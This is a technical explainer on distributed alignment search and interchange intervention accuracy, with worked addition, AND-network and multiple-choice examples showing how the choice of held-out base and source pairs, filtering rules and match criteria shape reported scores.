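# Interchange intervention accuracy and the design of held-out base and source pairs

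## What distributed alignment search does and what it is scored on

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained neural networks carry out internally. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with named intermediate steps, and DAS searches the network's internal state for a part that plays the role of one of those steps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method on small networks in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Researchers have since applied it to language models with billions of parameters. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses it to study how these models keep track of people's pronouns.

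The usual score for the result is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher takes two inputs, runs the network on one, and partway through overwrites part of its internal state with the corresponding part from the other input's run. The candidate algorithm predicts what the network should output after this swap, and IIA is the share of input pairs for which the prediction is correct. A high score is evidence that the network contains the hypothesised step. The strength of this evidence depends on which pairs the researcher chose and whether the same pairs had already guided the search.

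### Activations and the high-level model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers, called the activation at that layer and position. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, this vector typically has 4,096 entries. Later layers compute only from these vectors, so changing one can change the output.

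The candidate algorithm is the high-level model. It takes the form of a causal model: a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others. The running example here comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The task is the addition of two-digit numbers, and the hypothesis is that the network adds the way children learn to at school. Write $x_{10}$ and $x_1$ for the tens and ones digits of the first number, and $y_{10}$ and $y_1$ for those of the second. The high-level model has one intermediate variable of interest, the carry:

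$$\text{carry} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 > 9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last digit of the answer is $(x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10$, and the digits before it are given by $x_{10} + y_{10} + \text{carry}$. (The benchmark's main text says there is a carry when the ones digits sum to "greater than 10", which would leave 5+5 without one. Its appendix gives the correct rule.) For 17+25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry give 1+2+1 = 4, so the answer is 42.

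### The same swap in the algorithm and in the network

An interchange intervention needs a base input, which the model runs on, and a source input, which supplies a replacement value. For example, the base might be 17+25 and the source 30+47. The source's ones digits sum to 7, so its carry is 0. The high-level model then runs on the base with only the carry replaced by the source's value. The last digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1+2+0 = 3, so the expected output for this pair is 32.

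An output of 32 is informative because it is the correct answer to neither problem. If the network still outputs 42 after the corresponding swap, the swap either did not move the carry or moved something the network does not use. If it outputs 77, the answer to 30+47, the swap moved far more than the carry.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network as a causal model as well, only one with vastly more variables, so the same operation applies to it. The researcher runs the network on "30+47=" and stores the activation at some layer and token position. Then the researcher runs it on "17+25=", replaces some part of the activation at the same place with the stored values, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. An output of 32 is one piece of evidence that the replaced part holds the carry. A practical attraction of this kind of intervention,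 compared with adding noise or writing in zeros, is that the replacement values are ones the network really produces on some input. (The mixture of old and new values may still be one that no single input would produce.)

Correct answers alone cannot show which algorithm a network uses, because many algorithms give the same answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested four high-level models of how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, decides whether an amount of money lies between two prices. All four solve the task perfectly, so their outputs cannot distinguish them. Two check the amount against one or both of the price limits, one uses the midpoint of the price range, and one stores the whole range as a single variable. IIA reached or exceeded Alpaca's own task accuracy of 85 percent for the models that check limits, but peaked at around 72 percent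 for the other two.

### Why a variable may not sit in particular neurons

An intervention can swap all or part of an activation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts swapped the whole representation at a chosen location in a language network and compared the result with the high-level model. A smaller part could be a group of neurons, where a neuron is one entry of the activation vector, but a network has no particular reason to store one variable per neuron. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues explain in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), that a meaningful feature may lie along a direction that is a weighted combination of many neurons, and finding such a direction takes some extra machinery on top of the network.

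The original DAS paper has a toy network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, and a positive output counts as "true". The network is right on all four inputs, since (1,1) gives 0.08 and the other three give negative numbers.

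The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one that copies the first input and one that copies the second, and returns "true" if both are true. If $h_1$ is the copy of the first input, then the expected output for the base (0,1) and the source (1,1) is "true", because setting the first variable to its source value makes both variables true. In the network, $h_1$ takes its source value of 0.60 while $h_2$ keeps its base value of 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". The prediction fails because $h_2$ encodes part of the first input, and the swap does not change $h_2$.

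Suppose we now rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping. Its two coordinates are then exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first one turns (0,1) into (1,1). After we rotate forward again, the hidden neurons are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means "true", as predicted. The network already had the structure of the high-level model, along axes rotated 20 degrees from those of its neurons.

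The same thing happens in trained networks, where nobody put the rotation in by hand. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. For a high-level model with one variable for whether each pair matches, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 100 percent. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60 percent, and snapping the learned rotation to the nearest neuron axes gave 73 percent.

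### The distributed interchange formula

The toy example contains the whole operation: rotate, swap some coordinates, rotate back. With one source input it reads

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_{\text{rest}}\,R\,h_b + P_k\,R\,h_s\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the network's activations on the base and source inputs, both vectors of $d$ numbers taken at the same layer and position. The rotation $R$ is a $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix, so it turns vectors without stretching them, and its inverse $R^{-1}$ is its transpose. $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, while $P_{\text{rest}}$ sets the first $k$ to zero and keeps the others. The result $h^{*}$ replaces $h_b$ in the network. In the toy network, $d$ is 2, $k$ is 1, and $R$ is a rotation by −20 degrees.

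Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the operation in a more compact way that is easier to read once the idea is familiar:

$$h^{*} = h_b + Q\,(Q^{\top} h_s - Q^{\top} h_b)$$

$Q$ is a $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are the $k$ directions to be swapped (the first $k$ rows of $R$, transposed). The formula adds the source-minus-base difference along those directions to the base activation. The part of the base activation at right angles to them does not change. If $k$ equals $d$, the source activation replaces the base activation entirely. The other $d-k$ rows of $R$ do not affect the result, and many implementations learn only the $k$ directions.

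Both versions assume that the variable lies in a flat subspace. If a network stores it in a curved arrangement, no rotation will isolate it cleanly, and IIA will be below 100 percent even though the variable is present.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Fix the high-level model and pick the variable to look for, here the carry.

2. Choose a layer, a token position and a subspace size $k$. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, at each layer, with $k = 16$.

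3. Generate pairs of base and source inputs, and run the high-level model on each pair to get its expected output. This costs almost nothing, since the high-level model is a few lines of arithmetic. The choice of pairs, on the other hand, matters a great deal.

4. Freeze the network. Its weights stay exactly as they were, and so does the high-level model. Only the rotation can change.

5. Train the rotation. It starts from random orthogonal directions. For each pair, the network runs with the swap in place and produces a probability for every possible output. The loss is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the expected output, which for a deterministic high-level model comes down to

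$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(y^{*}_{b,s}\big)$$

   where $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs, $y^{*}_{b,s}$ is the expected output for that pair, and $p_R$ is the probability that the network gives it after the swap. Gradient descent works backwards through the frozen later layers and adjusts $R$ so that this probability rises. For the carry, the benchmark's training run was a single pass over about 30,000 pairs.

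6. Hold the rotation fixed and score it by IIA.

Distributed alignment search is scored on IIA, but IIA can't serve as the training loss. It counts matches, and the count does not change when $R$ changes by a tiny amount, so it provides no useful gradient. The loss is cross-entropy instead, because it changes smoothly with $R$.

Plain DAS needs a new run for every subspace size $k$ the researcher wants to try. Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace size along with the rotation. It uses a soft boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates that hardens into a binary mask by the end of training.

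### What the procedure finds for the carry

DAS has had little success so far in these two studies. In the benchmark, the best layer for DAS gave an IIA of 65 percent in Llama-3.1 8B and 35 percent in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues judged the Gemma result to be at chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Boundless DAS to look for a carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on problems where the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. A checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning gave the complete expected answer on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6 percent), and the finished model did so on eight (12.5 percent).

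These networks may have no carry variable, or they may have one that is spread over several positions or stored non-linearly. The experiments cannot tell these possibilities apart, but there is some reason to suspect that Llama has none. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as what month is six months after August. DAS located the two inputs with an IIA above 95 percent, and further analysis traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Those neurons represent the sum through periodic features, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which is very different from adding column by column. The carry is therefore a hypothesis that DAS can test, and it may well be false.

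### Why a learned rotation needs held-out pairs

Suppose a researcher swaps the first 64 neurons of a layer and measures how often the expected output appears across a sample of base and source pairs. Nothing in this procedure is fitted to those pairs, so a fresh sample drawn in the same way would give about the same score.

With a learned rotation, the swap depends only on which $k$-dimensional subspace the rotation picks out, and choosing such a subspace in $d$ dimensions means setting $k(d-k)$ free parameters. For $k = 16$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is 65,280 parameters. Boundless DAS can use many more. In Dalton's run on the fine-tuned checkpoint, it selected 2,137 of the 4,096 dimensions, which means about 4.2 million free parameters were fitted using 1,024 training pairs.

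With this freedom, training fits whatever rotation lowers the loss on the training pairs. Suppose most of the sources with a carry of 0 happened to contain the number 30. A direction that separates 30 from other numbers would then do nearly as well in training as a direction for the carry. The two directions could be distinguished only on pairs without that coincidence, so the hypothesis should be judged by the score on pairs that were not used to fit the rotation. Published figures are not always calculated this way. The 100 percent for the matching task above is a score on training pairs, although the paper's appendix also plots accuracy on unseen pairs.

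Swapping whole neurons avoids the problem only if researchers choose the neurons in advance. Geiger and colleagues' baseline neuron search involved no training, but it tried up to 32 groupings per layer on the matching task and kept the one with the highest IIA. Picking the best of 32 is also a form of fitting, though a very small one compared with adjusting 65,280 numbers.

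## How interchange intervention accuracy is computed

There are two published definitions of interchange intervention accuracy, and they differ in which pairs of inputs the average covers.

### All pairs, or a distribution over pairs

In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues average over every possible combination of inputs. With one source input, the formula is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^{2}} \sum_{b \in I} \sum_{s \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[\tau(N_R(b,s)) = y^{*}_{b,s}\big]$$

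$I$ is the set of inputs and $|I|$ is its size. $N_R(b,s)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when the rotation $R$ determines which part of the activation comes from source $s$, and $y^{*}_{b,s}$ is the expected output. The bracket equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 otherwise. The function $\tau$ converts the network's output into an output of the high-level model. In the toy AND network, it turns any positive number into "true". In a language model, it is a rule for reading an answer off the token probabilities, and more than one rule is reasonable.

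A researcher can also replace several variables at once, each from its own source. For the price task, one source might supply the value for whether the amount is above the lower limit, and another the value for whether it is below the upper limit. With $m$ sources, the sum runs over $|I|^{m+1}$ combinations.

The second definition comes from *Causal Abstraction*, where Geiger and colleagues write the score as an expectation:

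$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s) \sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\tau(N_R(b,s)) = y^{*}_{b,s}\big]\Big]$$

$P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, which here amounts to a rule for drawing pairs. If $P$ gives every pair the same probability, this formula reduces to the first one; otherwise, the score can be quite different. Two researchers with the same network, rotation and high-level model can therefore correctly report different values of IIA because they drew their pairs differently.

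Geiger and colleagues treat IIA, which is an average, as one of a broader family of measures. They point out that an earlier definition of approximate abstraction instead used the largest discrepancy over all interventions, so the worst failure determined the score. With an average, a network can score 99 percent even if it fails on every pair of one kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than one percent of the draws.

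The full sum is rarely practical. If both numbers run from 10 to 99, there are 8,100 addition problems and about 66 million pairs. The price task of Wu and colleagues allows roughly 250 million different prompts, and so about $6 \times 10^{16}$ pairs. In practice researchers draw $n$ pairs from $P$ and report the share that match:

$$\widehat{\text{IIA}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\tau(N_R(b_i,s_i)) = y^{*}_{b_i,s_i}\big]$$

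If the pairs are independent, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{\text{IIA}(1-\text{IIA})/n}$. That is 1.5 percentage points for an IIA of 65 percent on 1,000 pairs, and about 4 points for the eight matches in 64 pairs that Dalton found in Olmo. Pairs that share a base or a source are not independent, so the real uncertainty is often somewhat larger.

### When the base is its own source

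Suppose the base and the source are both 17+25. The source activation is then identical to the base activation, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer. In the high-level model the carry stays 1, so the expected output is 42. The pair counts as a match exactly when the network adds 17 and 25 correctly.

If the base and source are the same input in every pair, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network agrees with the high-level model, as Geiger and colleagues note in the theory paper. This is ordinary task accuracy when the high-level model always solves the task. It is the same for every rotation, including a random one, so these pairs cannot be used to locate the carry. The all-pairs formula includes them, but they are only one pair in 8,100 in two-digit addition.

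### Four pairs worked by hand

Here is the calculation for four pairs from the addition task, with invented network outputs. The swapped variable is the carry.

| Base | Source | Carry in base → source | Ordinary output | Expected output | Network after swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17+25 | 30+47 | 1 → 0 | 42 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 17+25 | 18+36 | 1 → 1 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 1 |
| 12+34 | 27+15 | 0 → 1 | 46 | 56 | 46 | 0 |
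| 12+34 | 21+43 | 0 → 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 1 |

Three of the four outputs match, so IIA is 3/4. The first and third pairs are output-changing: their expected output differs from what the network would ordinarily return. On these the score is 1/2. The other two are output-preserving, and on these it is 2/2. In general,

$$\text{IIA} = w \cdot \text{IIA}_{\text{changing}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{IIA}_{\text{preserving}}$$

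where $w$ is the share of output-changing pairs. Here $w$ is 1/2. A single figure of 75 percent hides the fact that the network removed a carry when it should have but did not add one. (A swap with no effect at all would have scored 2/4 on these pairs.)

IIA also does not show how a pair failed. In the third row, the network returned its ordinary answer, 46. Returning the source's answer, 42, would have suggested a different fault, as would returning 57, which has the right tens digit but the wrong ones digit. All three outputs score 0, so the wrong outputs are worth examining as well as counting.

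### What counts as a match

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can contain over 100,000 tokens. The strictest common rule counts an output as correct only if the expected answer is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A more lenient rule requires only that it be the most probable of the allowed answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or the letters A to D.

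The lenient rule can never give a lower score on the same pairs, because if the expected answer is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, it is also the most probable of the allowed answers. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a swap leaves the network with 6 percent of its probability on "Yes", 4 percent on "No" and 90 percent on unrelated words. Under the lenient rule, this counts as a "Yes", even though the swap has evidently destroyed the network's ability to answer the question.

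Accuracy can be much higher when the model's answer is chosen from only the answer options than when it is chosen from the whole vocabulary. The benchmark that supplies the addition task also has four-option questions about the colours of objects. When only the four option letters are compared, GPT-2 Small picks the right one 30 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. When all tokens are compared, it is right on at most 6 percent of the questions in any of nine reworded versions of the set. These are task accuracies, not IIAs, but IIA uses the same scoring rule after a swap, so it can differ between the two methods in the same way.

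The strict rule, however, may mark "yes" as wrong because the high-level model returned "Yes", even though the network has plainly given the right answer. Wu and colleagues similarly list the metric's rigidity among the things that can make a network look worse at a task than it is. A sensible compromise is to let $\tau$ map a few spellings to the same answer while still choosing the network's output from the whole vocabulary.

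Llama-3.1 stores a number like 42 as one token, whereas Gemma-2 splits it into "4" and "2". For models that split numbers, the benchmark generates as many tokens as the correct answer has digits and requires all of them to match. Checking only the first token would accept some wrong answers. For example, with the base 17+25 and the source 30+47, the swap should change the output from 42 to 32, but 39 would also pass because it starts with 3. Fixing the number of tokens can also accept a wrong answer, since a network about to write 320 would be cut off at 32 and marked correct.

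The number of tokens in the answer can also affect comparisons between models. A model that got each of two digits right 80 percent of the time, independently, would get the whole answer right only 64 percent of the time. Tokenization probably explains part of Llama's lead over Gemma in the addition results, and the benchmark's creators favour this explanation. Some of the difference may therefore have little to do with whether either model computes a carry.

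(One task in the benchmark does without matching altogether and compares differences between logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities.)

### Dropping inputs the network gets wrong

The high-level model usually gives the right answer on every input, while the network usually gets some wrong. If the network cannot add 17 and 25, a failed swap on that base is little evidence about whether the researcher has found the carry. Many researchers therefore remove the inputs the network gets wrong before computing IIA.

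The benchmark behind the addition task removes an example if the network gives the wrong answer on the base or on any source used with it. This can discard a lot of data. On the benchmark's questions about cities, Llama-3.1 8B answers 66.5 percent correctly. If a pair needed two correct answers and errors fell independently, about 44 percent of pairs would survive. (Half of the sources in that task are Wikipedia sentences that ask no question, so the real loss is smaller.)

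In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) filter groups of prompts instead of individual pairs. Their benchmark evaluates sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features. One of its tests uses RAVEL, a dataset of prompts about the attributes of entities such as cities and Nobel Prize winners. For example, a successful intervention makes the language model answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The researchers have the model complete every prompt, then keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which it is most accurate. This rule can keep a prompt about a famous city that the model answers incorrectly and remove one about an obscure city that it answers correctly.

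Filtering changes the population that the score averages over. The pair-by-pair rule keeps only pairs on which the network already agrees with the high-level model about both inputs, and the RAVEL test keeps only well-known entities in phrasings the model handles well. Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of DAS on several attributes at once, combined with a learned mask, and it scored 0.87 on 3,000 test examples. This score is the average of one figure for changing the intended attribute and another for leaving the others alone, so it does not depend on the ratio of the two kinds of example. It does not measure how well the method works on entities the model knows poorly.

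IIA computed only on the pairs that pass a filter can leave IIA on the full set very uncertain. If a filter keeps 44 percent of pairs and IIA on those is 90 percent, IIA on the full set could be anywhere from 40 to 96 percent, depending on the results for the discarded pairs. A published score should therefore come with the filtering rule and the share of pairs kept.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on Alpaca. They used the high-level model that checks the amount against both price limits, and took the highest IIA over the layers and token positions they tried.

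| Inputs in the evaluation | Task accuracy | Peak IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Only those Alpaca answers correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only those Alpaca answers wrongly | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Keeping only correct inputs raised the peak IIA by just two points, so filtering hardly changes the conclusion in this case. More surprisingly, the pattern of IIA across layers and positions on the 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84 with the pattern on all inputs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails, and perhaps only narrowly misses the right answer.

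The correlation is decent evidence for this. The 0.71 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task has only two answers. When Alpaca wrongly says "No", the correct answer is "Yes". On an output-changing pair, the expected output is the opposite of the correct answer, "No", so a swap with no effect would match on every such pair in this set. The right baseline for the 0.71 is the score a no-effect swap would get on the same examples, not the task accuracy of zero.

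### Why task accuracy usually limits the score

Even when a swap makes the network behave exactly as if it had computed the source's carry itself, the answer can still be wrong. The remaining layers have to turn the carry and the other digits into an answer, and they will produce their usual errors. The network may also have computed the wrong carry for the source. A correct hypothesis should therefore produce an IIA of about 85 percent for a network that is right 85 percent of the time.

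This makes raw scores hard to compare. Wu and colleagues deal with the problem in their heat maps by rescaling IIA between a baseline score and task accuracy:

$$\text{rescaled IIA} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{\text{task accuracy} - \text{baseline}}$$

At one location in Alpaca, the model with both price limits has an IIA of 0.83, and replacing the learned rotation with a random one gives 0.53. Task accuracy is 0.85, so the rescaled score is (0.83 − 0.53)/(0.85 − 0.53), or 94 percent. The model that stores the whole price range peaks at 0.72, but its random baseline is about 0.60, so its rescaled score is around 48 percent. The 11-point gap between the raw scores understates how much better the first model does.

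Interchange intervention accuracy can exceed task accuracy, however. The simplest of the four Alpaca hypotheses, which checks only the lower limit, reached 0.90. Wu and colleagues suggest that an intervention sometimes puts the network in a better state. In the addition task, for example, a network might fail to register the carry in 17+25 and answer 32. If the source is 18+36, and the network registered that carry clearly, the swap corrects the output to 42. The overall score exceeds task accuracy only if such repairs outnumber the cases where a source passes on a wrong value. Training can favor repairs because the loss rewards the expected output even when the network would normally get the base wrong.

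The score can also exceed task accuracy if the high-level model predicts the network's mistakes. Suppose a network carries only when the ones digits sum to more than 10, so it answers 15+25 with 30. If the ones digits are random, it makes this kind of mistake on 9 percent of problems, and its task accuracy is 91 percent. But a high-level model with the same faulty rule would predict all its answers, and IIA could be 100 percent. Wu and colleagues note that a perfect score is possible without perfect task accuracy, provided that the high-level model explains the errors. Most researchers instead use an algorithm that solves the task as their hypothesis, so the network's unexplained errors lower the score.

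### One number from many layers

Researchers usually train a separate rotation at each of many layers and token positions, so an experiment produces a grid of IIAs, one for each location. To summarize the grid in a single number, some report the highest IIA and others report an average.

The benchmark with the addition task reports both. For its four-option questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the right option (first, second, third or fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position. DAS gave these results for the position variable:

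| IIA for the position variable, in percent | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over layers | 77 | 77 | 78 |
| Best layer | 93 | 91 | 100 |

IIA at the best layer is the natural measure of whether the network represents the variable anywhere. The variable need not be present in every layer, because the network must first compute it and may later copy it to another token position or stop using it. If IIA is 100 percent in 8 of 32 layers and 50 percent in the rest, the mean is 62.5 percent, even though the hypothesis is entirely right about those 8 layers. The mean also depends on which layers the researcher includes, but it is better for comparing methods because a method cannot score well by succeeding at only one location.

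In Qwen, swapping the entire activation, with no rotation, gives a best-layer IIA of 99 percent for the position variable, compared with 100 percent for DAS. The mean IIAs are 49 and 78 percent, respectively. Evidently, there is a place in Qwen where the activation contains little that matters apart from the position of the answer, so no search for a subspace is needed there. Elsewhere, the activation mixes the position with other information, and the learned subspace improves accuracy.

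The benchmark computes its mean by taking the highest score across token positions at each layer, then averaging over layers. Wu and colleagues select more heavily, reporting Alpaca figures that are maxima over both layers and positions, from the best of three training runs. Choosing a maximum in this way tends to raise a score.

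## Choosing the base and source pairs

A researcher who chooses the pairs also chooses how many of them should change the output, and this can move the score as much as the quality of the rotation does. Write $p$ for the share of output-changing pairs (called $w$ above), $a$ for the accuracy on them, and $b$ for the accuracy on the output-preserving pairs. The earlier split of IIA is then

$$\text{IIA} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

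Suppose a rotation has $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0.95$. Test sets with different mixes would give it these scores:

| Share of output-changing pairs | IIA of this rotation | IIA of a swap with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The highest score is the least impressive one. A swap with no effect leaves the ordinary output in place, so it matches every output-preserving pair and scores $1-p$. An IIA of 0.88 is only 8 points above that floor, while 0.60 on a test set made up entirely of output-changing pairs is 60 points above it. (The floor is exactly $1-p$ only if the network answers every base correctly. Otherwise it is somewhat lower in a task with many possible answers.)

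Of the 100 combinations of two ones digits, 45 sum to more than 9, so a random addition problem has a carry with probability 0.45. If the base and source are both chosen at random, their carries differ with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. A swap with no effect is scored correct whenever the carries match, so its IIA is about 0.505. An IIA of 50 percent on such pairs is therefore no evidence that the swapped activations encode the carry.

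### Pairs that tell hypotheses apart

An output-changing pair can still be weak evidence, because a swap that moved the wrong thing may happen to produce the expected output. The base 17+25 and the source 30+47 make a strong pair, since each thing the swap might move leads to a different output:

| What the swap moves from 30+47 into 17+25 | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 37 |
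| The first digit of the answer | 72 |
| The last digit of the answer | 47 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

An output of 32 is evidence against all five alternatives, and any other number in the table is a clue to what the swap moved instead. A good pair has an expected output that differs from the base's ordinary output, from the source's, and from whatever a rival variable would produce. The last condition is the hardest to meet because researchers can only check it for rivals they have thought of.

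Random addition pairs are fairly good at distinguishing a swap of the carry from a swap of something else. If all the numbers run from 10 to 99, copying the source's whole answer gives the expected output on about 0.7 percent of pairs, and moving the sum of the ones digits gives it on 10 percent. However, the base and source have the same carry in about half of random pairs, and on those pairs a swap that does nothing always gives the expected output.

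### Tasks with two answers

In a yes-or-no task, a single pair cannot give each explanation a different output. For example, in the price task that Wu and colleagues gave to Alpaca, the limits could be 3.00 and 8.00 dollars, and the swapped variable could be whether the amount is above the lower limit. If the base amount is 2.00 and the source amount is 9.00, the correct answer to both is "No". After the swap, the base amount counts as above the lower limit and below the upper one in the high-level model, so the expected output is "Yes".

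This is about as good as a pair can be when there are only two possible answers, because neither a swap with no effect nor a copy of the source's answer would produce "Yes". But if the network answers "No", the researcher can't tell which of the two happened, and a swap that pushes the network toward "Yes" on every input would still pass.

Other pairs are worse because copying the source's answer would also succeed on them. When the base amount is 5.00, the answer is "Yes", and a swap can change it only if the source amount is below the lower limit. The source's own answer is then "No", which is also the expected output. Pairing the same base with a source of 9.00 can expose copying. Both amounts are above the lower limit, so the output should stay "Yes", whereas a copied answer would be "No". In a two-answer task, the evidence has to come from the pattern of successes over several kinds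 of pair, so the mix is even more important.

### Addition pairs in MIB

For the carry, Mueller and colleagues use equal numbers of random pairs and pairs designed around the carry. In both their preprint and the version published at ICML in 2025, they describe the designed pairs as ones that "do not change" the carry. This appears to be a mistake, because the carry does change in their example, where the base is 17+75 and the source is 11+71. The ones digits sum to 12 in the base and to 2 in the source, so the carry goes from 1 to 0. In the same passage, they also require these pairs to change the output, and in an appendix to the preprint, they describe sources that introduce a carry when the base has none and remove it when the base has one.

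The design is meant to hold the rest of the problem fixed. Both problems in the example have tens digits of 1 and 7, and both answers end in 2. A swap that moves something besides the carry will then probably do no harm, because the other things it moves are the same in both problems.

This also makes the pair easy to pass for the wrong reason. The expected output is 82, which is also the answer to 11+71. Copying that whole answer would succeed, as would moving its first digit or the sum of the ones digits. Of the possibilities in the table above, the pair rules out only a swap that moves nothing and one that moves only the last digit.

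If the other designed pairs follow the same pattern, a swap with no effect would score 0 percent on the designed half of the combined test and about 50 percent on the random half, or about 25 percent overall. A swap that just copies the source's answer would score 100 percent on the designed half and about 1 percent on the random half, or roughly 50 percent overall. Replacing the entire activation in Llama-3.1 8B scores 45 percent at the best layer, close to the score expected from copying.

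DAS reaches 65 percent in Llama at its best layer. This could reflect real success on both the designed half of the pairs and the random half. It could also come from a rotation that is perfect on the designed pairs but scores only 30 percent on the random ones, well below the score for doing nothing. Such a rotation would be moving the answer, or part of it, and not the carry. A separate score for each half would be much more useful, because the combined figure is consistent with both cases.

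(The conference version gives 69 percent for Gemma-2 2B, far above the 35 percent mentioned earlier, but still describes the results for both models as only faint signs of success.)

### Multiple-choice pairs

For the questions about the colours of objects, Mueller and colleagues want to distinguish the position of the right option from its letter. They change the position, the letters, or both. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the right one is third, so the answer is C. Three invented sources show what each change can test:

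| Source question | Source's own answer | Expected output if the position moves | Expected output if the letter moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option first, letters A, B, C, D | A | A | A |
| Right option third, letters K, P, T, W | T | C | T |
| Right option first, letters K, P, T, W | K | A | K |

If the base and source differ only in position, both hypotheses predict A, so the pair can't distinguish them. If they differ only in their letters, a position swap should leave the answer at C, as would a swap with no effect. If they differ in both, A means the swap moved the position, K means it moved the letter, and C means it moved neither. With equal numbers of the three kinds of pair, an intervention that only copied the source's letter would score 33 percent on the position variable, and so would one that did nothing.

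For the letter variable, by contrast, the expected output is the source's own answer in every row, so none of these pairs can distinguish swapping a subspace for the letter from copying everything at that location. This is expected because the letter is the high-level model's final output, and replacing it with the source's letter should produce the source's answer.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

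*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset on cities and other entities, takes a more systematic approach to output-preserving pairs. It tests whether a subspace holds one attribute of an entity separately from its other attributes. Each test example has a base prompt that asks for an attribute of one entity, a source prompt that mentions another entity, and the attribute to be moved. If the base prompt asks for the attribute being moved, the expected output is the source entity's value. Otherwise, it is the base entity's value.

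Say the attribute is the continent, the base is about Paris and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". A base prompt that asks for Paris's continent should now give "Asia". A base prompt that asks what people in Paris speak should still give "French". Huang and colleagues score these two requirements separately. Write $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, and $N_F(x, x')$ for the network's output on base $x$ when the subspace $F$ takes its value from source $x'$. For a base $x$ that asks about attribute $A$ of $E$, and a source $x'$ that mentions $E'$,

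$$\text{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[N_F(x, x') = A_{E'}]\big]$$

For every other attribute $B$, with a base $x_B$ that asks about $B$,

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[N_F(x_B, x') = B_E]\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes. The summary score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big)$$

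Cause measures whether swapping the subspace transfers the intended attribute, and Iso (short for isolation) measures whether it leaves the others unchanged. Disentangle therefore behaves like IIA with $p$ set to about one half. If the two cities differ in every attribute, a swap with no effect has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, a swap that transfers everything about the city has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, and both get a Disentangle score of 0.5. If the cities share a value, as Paris and Madrid share a continent, the expected output for that attribute is the same whether or not the swap transferred it, so these swaps can score above 0.5.

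A Disentangle score of 0.80 could come from a Cause of 0.60 and an Iso of 1, or from a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0.60. These are different findings, so both components are worth reporting alongside the average.

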